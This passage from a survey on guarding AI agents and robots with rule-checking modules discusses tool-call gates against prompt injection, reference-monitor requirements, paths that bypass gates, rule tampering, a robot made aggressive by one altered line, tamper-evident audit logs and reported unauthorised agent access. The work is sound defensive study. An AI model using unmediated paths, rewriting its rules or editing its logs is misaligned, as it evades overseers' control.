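| Progent | People, or a language model for each task | Type checks and a solver that finds overlaps | In the automatic version, it writes and updates the rules |
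| FORGE | A language model | People, plus checks against the policy's clauses | No |
| NOMOS | A language model, with conditions prepared by people | Table lookups and replayed conversations | No |
| SOTERIA | A language model, with corrections by people | People | It writes the plan, but the monitor decides without it |

Rules written for one task can be too loose. Yu and colleagues ran Progent's automatic version on the banking attacks, and 5.6% of them succeeded. Most of the successful attacks involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month". Such a request doesn't specify an account, so rules derived from it can't separate the right account from the attacker's. Progent also completed fewer legitimate tasks than NOMOS, 62.5% compared with 70.8%, though the difference could be due to chance.

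A language model that judges every call can interpret a vague clause without a prepared list of conditions. Yu and colleagues built such a judge for the airline, modelled on a system called PolicyGuard. With a strong model, the agent completed about as many tasks under this judge as with NOMOS, but the simulated conversations took 74% longer. With a model small enough for a company to run itself, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, half as many as with NOMOS. It seems sensible to use fixed rules for clauses that software can check and have a model or a person judge the rest. These checks all assume complete mediation, meaning that the agent can reach tools only through the gate.

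### Duties to act and expected consequences

These gates mostly enforce prohibitions and conditions on permission. Under the airline policy, if the customer has already flown part of a booking, "the agent cannot help and transfer is needed". This gives the agent a duty to transfer the customer to a human, as well as a limit on what it may do. The NOMOS rule for this sentence blocks the cancellation but doesn't require the transfer, so an agent that just ended the conversation would comply with the rule.

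Kekatos and colleagues call their five rules obligations, but each one only sets a condition on a risky action. SOTERIA comes closer to enforcing a duty to act. One of its Toolathlon specifications requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate that only blocks calls can't enforce this, just as it can't enforce the ward robot's duty to alert a nurse. SOTERIA verifies that every successful path through the plan includes reading the file back, and checks again at the end of the task. But all 98 of its specifications begin with "for every call", so an agent that never called a tool would satisfy them all. Nothing in Yu and colleagues' descriptions of the other five gates suggests that they enforce duties to act.

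SOTERIA's language could express the missing duty to transfer:

∀c: NoFlown. c.result = false → ∃c′: Transfer. c ≺ c′

The formula requires a transfer whenever the check shows that the customer has already flown, so the agent would also have to transfer a customer who only wanted to add a bag. It would be better to start the duty when the gate blocks a cancellation because the customer has already flown, and to prevent the agent from closing the conversation until it has made the transfer. The SLEEC rules for care robots already pair triggers with required responses in this way.

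NOMOS and SOTERIA take the company's policy as given and don't choose rules by their consequences. The descriptions of the other gates don't mention comparing rival rules by expected utility. A company could make that comparison itself before installing a gate, using figures like those from AgentDojo. Suppose attackers target 10 of every 10,000 tasks. In banking, the gate would prevent about 5 successful attacks and cause about 830 legitimate tasks to fail. It would be worth using if a successful attack were more than about 180 times as bad as a failed task, which seems likely when the attacker can empty an account. In Slack, the gate would prevent about 7 attacks and cause about 7,600 failures, so an attack would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as a failed task.

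The attack rate in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If attackers targeted 100 tasks instead of 10, the thresholds would fall to about 18 and 107. A rule-utilitarian designer would also compare the gate with milder rules, such as one that asks the user to confirm any recipient the agent found in something it read. AgentDojo can't test that rule, because its users can't reply after their first message.

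## Protecting the module and its rules

A tool-call gate can't stop an action that never passes through it, and it is useless if the agent can rewrite its rules. Security engineers faced both problems long before there were language models. In 1972 a panel advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might turn out to be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, presents the panel's main idea, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

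1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

### Every action has to reach the checker

Anderson treats programs that are exempt from the check as part of the security mechanism, so they must be tamper-proof and verifiable too. This applies to Ethan's ordinary flight plans, which skip the ethical comparison, so nobody should be able to alter them without a new check. It also applies to the code below the ethical layer that Bremner and colleagues built. The layer approves tasks, such as walking to a location, and the code turns each task into movements that no rule checks.

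Tool-call gates are reference monitors for software agents. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor works out the state each call would produce and blocks the call if the policy forbids that state. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks each action with a logic program.

A verified rule applies only to the actions that reach the checker. A proof that a gate blocks every unapproved deletion covers only the deletions the agent submits to the gate. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the tool-call stage can check only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor therefore sits at the edge of an isolated environment and checks everything that leaves. In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems without authorisation, according to a July disclosure by Anthropic and OpenAI's August *OpenAI-Hugging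 Face Incident Technical Report*.

Proofs about a gate usually assume complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the gate. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proves what its gate, SoundGate, does with the actions it receives, but relies on the gate's position in the software to ensure that it receives them all. In one demonstration, a tool ran on a network whose only outside connection was through the gate. The proof was still useful because it exposed two bugs in the gate.

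Engineers can at least count the paths around a rule-checking module. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) puts a gate in the kernel, the core of an operating system, and lists 59 paths from agents to the system. Six of them reach resources without passing the gate. Son withdrew an earlier claim of 100% mediation, and the new count is more useful because engineers can use it to decide where to work next.

### Tampering and size

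Many agents' rules are instructions in the language model's prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that such rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements. The model receives the instructions along with the user's request and the contents of files, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Their paper also compares agents with a list of 116 operating-system mechanisms. Only 11 have a full equivalent in agents, and 65, most of them protections, are missing.

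A rule-checking module should therefore run as a separate program with its own permissions. The agent can submit candidate behaviours and read the verdicts, but it can't write to the rules or to the module's record of the facts. This is harder to arrange for agents that learn new ethical rules or replace their own components, as Costantini proposes, because these agents must be able to change some of what the module protects.

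Anderson rejected an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions as too large to verify. Son's kernel is probably larger, since it has about 194,000 lines of code and a line usually becomes several instructions. The gate is only part of the kernel, but a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could disable the gate. The decision module that Bremner and colleagues verified has two rules, each with a short comparison function, but the robot also depends on a simulator and a planner that they didn't verify.

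Hiring a team to attack the module doesn't replace this analysis. The Air Force had used such teams, and every one that Anderson's panel knew of had broken in. But Anderson writes that if a team fails to break in, the system's security is unknown.

### Three places for the check

Arkin's governor is separate from the controller, whereas Ethan compares plans as part of the agent's plan selection. A third option is to build the check into the operating system.

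| | Separate governor | Inside plan selection | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every action reach it? | Only actions on the route it guards | Only actions that the agent chooses through its plans | Yes, if every route to the hardware passes through it |
| Can the agent change it? | No, if it has its own permissions | Possibly, because they are one program | No, if the agent has fewer privileges |
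| Can engineers verify it? | Most easily, because it is small and separate | Only together with the agent's program | With difficulty, because so much code has the same privileges |

A test such as double effect requires access to the agent's beliefs and intentions. A check inside plan selection has that access directly, but a governor has to rely on what the agent reports. Writing the governor as a BDI program, as Bremner and colleagues do, makes the governor's reasons readable but doesn't give it access to the controller's intentions.

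### Building ethics into the operating system

In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue for the third option with a story set in 2084. A company removes the expensive ethical controls from its hospital robots, then installs COLT, a module that gives them empathy. One robot looks after a dying man whose young daughter will be left with nothing. The robot watches a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and COLT decides that the robot should do the same. The few safety rules left in the operating system don't stop the robot, because they prevent only obvious, immediate harm.

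In a second example, terrorists steal a military robot and delete its ethical controls, which are excellent but run above the operating system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare such controls to a car's speed limiter, which is of little use if the owner can disable it and still drive the car. They propose that every robot operating system include an "ethical substrate" between all higher-level software and the robot's sensors and motors. The substrate would have to approve every action and, ideally, every addition, update or deletion of a module.

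Bringsjord and Giancola give a formal version in their slides. A robot consists of a substrate rs, which nobody can remove or modify, and removable modules m₁, ..., mₙ. The substrate and each module have a knowledge base in logic, even if a module is a neural network inside. In the 2015 proposal, each module also declares which states it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden. Let D(m) be everything that module m declares, K the robot's knowledge of the world, and R the robot's own duties and prohibitions. A weak check tests each module alone:

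K ∪ D(m) ⊢ ⊥

This means that a contradiction follows from the robot's knowledge and the module's declarations. The substrate tests everything together:

K ∪ R ∪ D(m₁) ∪ ... ∪ D(mₙ) ⊢ ⊥

In the worked example, the module COLT outputs a duty that the robot ought to take care of the patient's needs. Another module, GEN, supplies the facts that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any. The robot's own knowledge includes the facts that it can't give money it doesn't have and that its only other way to get money is to sell drugs, which is illegal. The robot's rules forbid illegal acts. Each module passes the weak check, which leaves out the robot's own rules and never combines COLT's duty with GEN's facts. When all of this was combined, the theorem prover SNARK found a contradiction.

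Like the hospital proof, the example depends on the assumption that the robot always does what it ought to do. The check would have passed when the company installed COLT, because GEN had no information about this patient then. The substrate therefore has to repeat the check as the facts change.

If the check fails, the substrate can reject the new module or look for the smallest set of changes that removes the contradiction. The second option is risky if "smallest" means the fewest changes, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest it might. Deleting the ban on illegal acts is a single change that would remove the contradiction, so the repair procedure should not be able to alter the robot's own rules.

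### Objections to the proposal

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge several obstacles. Their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of hospital or military robots. Few people are trained to verify software, and the substrate would add a very expressive logic to an operating system that is already hard to verify. Their own robot didn't meet the requirement, because it used its ethical reasoning only when it classified a situation as ethically charged.

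The check on modules also depends on accurate declarations. Logic can in principle describe any program, but that doesn't mean anyone can list what a neural network treats as obligatory. The substrate's approval of each action is a useful second defence because it applies regardless of what the module declared.

The stolen robot argument is weaker than it looks because thieves with enough skill could replace the whole operating system. Embedding the ethics makes removal harder but not impossible. If nobody can modify the substrate, nobody can correct an error in its rules like the reversed numbering in Ethan's brake-failure listing. It seems better to make only the checking program unmodifiable and keep the rules in a file that authorised people can replace, although that file would need protection too.

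### One altered line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how much a small change to a robot's ethical layer can alter its behavior. Two Nao robots played a game with two buttons on the floor, one that earned a reward and one that incurred a penalty. One Nao stood in for a human and chose a button without being told which was which. The other had this information and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one. It predicted that the human would go to whichever button it pointed to.

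The layer scored each predicted outcome for the human (q_h) and for the robot (q_r) by each one's distance from the wrong button, using the same curve as in the experiment with the dangerous locations. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the one line of code that combined these scores into a total.

| Version | Total score | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
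|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | The robot does nothing | The robot points to the correct button, and the human switches |
| Competitive | q_r | The robot takes the correct button and blocks the human | The robot takes the correct button and lets the human lose |
| Aggressive | −q_h | The robot points to the wrong button, and the human switches | The robot does nothing |

The aggressive robot gained nothing by making the human lose. It used the same forecasts as the ethical version, so better forecasts would have made it more effective at causing harm. The line of code that scores outcomes is therefore as critical to protect as the motors. A proof about the original version also does not apply to the altered one.

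The experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could make the change, because Vanderelst and Winfield had full access to the code. The "human" was programmed to follow the robot's advice, but a real person might stop trusting it after losing a few times. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit ethics makes robots uniquely vulnerable, since a few rules control so much behaviour, but they didn't try to corrupt an ordinary robot for comparison. Keeping the critical rules in one place also makes them easier to guard and check, which is why Anderson recommended centralising security functions in a few modules.

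They conclude that the risk raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one game, but the risk is a good reason not to install such a module without protecting its rules.

### Who may change the rules

Vanderelst and Winfield would deny users and support engineers any access to a robot's ethical settings. They suggest protecting the rules from hackers by encrypting them or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server, though they expect that a determined attacker who steals the keys could get past either measure. No technical measure stops a dishonest manufacturer, so they look to regulation, standards and the fear of being found out.

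A digital signature suits the rules better than encryption, which would hide them from patients and inspectors who have good reasons to read them. Anyone can read a signed file, and the module can detect whether it has changed since an authorised person signed it.

The designer also has to decide what happens when authentication fails. In the 2018 paper, the robot carries on without its explicit ethics. In the preprint (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), the failure disables the robot. Son's gate similarly denies every tool call if its checking model is unavailable. Carrying on without ethics seems the worst choice for a care robot, but a disabled robot can't call a nurse. The robot could instead return to the last signed rules and limit itself to a few safe tasks.

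Numerical thresholds need the same protection as rules. Bremner and colleagues' robot treats two tasks as equally safe for the human if both keep the human more than 1.5 metres from danger. If somebody lowered this threshold to half a metre, a task that leaves the human 60 centimetres from danger would count as just as safe as one that leaves them 2 metres away, and the robot would follow orders in choosing between them. The model checker wouldn't detect the change, because it takes the results of these comparisons as given. Engineers should therefore rerun the scenario tests as well as the proofs after every change.

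In a hospital, one person could propose a change and another could approve it after the tests and proofs have passed. The record should contain the old and new versions, both people's names, the reason for the change and the test results.

### The ethical black box

The robot built by Bremner and colleagues has an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It stores, with the time of each entry:

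- the locations of the robot, the human and the objects
- the candidate tasks and their scores on each measure
- the agent's beliefs at each step
- the rules it applied and how it compared the tasks
- the task it selected and sent to the controller

An investigator can use this list to reconstruct why the robot stepped in front of someone. But the list doesn't include the version of the rules or the thresholds, and without those the investigator can't tell whether a rule was bad or had been altered. Bremner and colleagues want outsiders to have access to such records, because companies have so far let only their own experts see the data from partly autonomous vehicles.

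The agent shouldn't be able to edit the audit log. Li and colleagues found that today's agents write their own. Son's gate writes the log itself and links the entries with hashes, short codes calculated from the contents. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Keeping a copy of the latest hash on another computer would reveal an attempt to rewrite the whole chain.

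### Overriding a verdict

Bremner and colleagues' robot follows Asimov's laws, which rank obedience below human safety but don't distinguish between people. On a hospital ward, a visitor's order would therefore count as much as a doctor's.

Any member of staff should be able to stop a robot, except during tasks where stopping is dangerous, but permission to do something the rules forbid should come from an identified person with authority over that kind of decision. That permission should cover one action, expire soon and be recorded. A few rules, such as the ban on overriding a patient's refusal, could allow no exceptions. If staff keep overriding the same rule, they should propose a change to it.

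People also need time to decide. *Kairos* allows the monitor to hold an action's effects in a staging area instead of approving or refusing them at once. If the answer is no, the monitor has to tell the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the action had taken place. Holding the effects works for an email or a payment, but not for a robot about to step in front of somebody.
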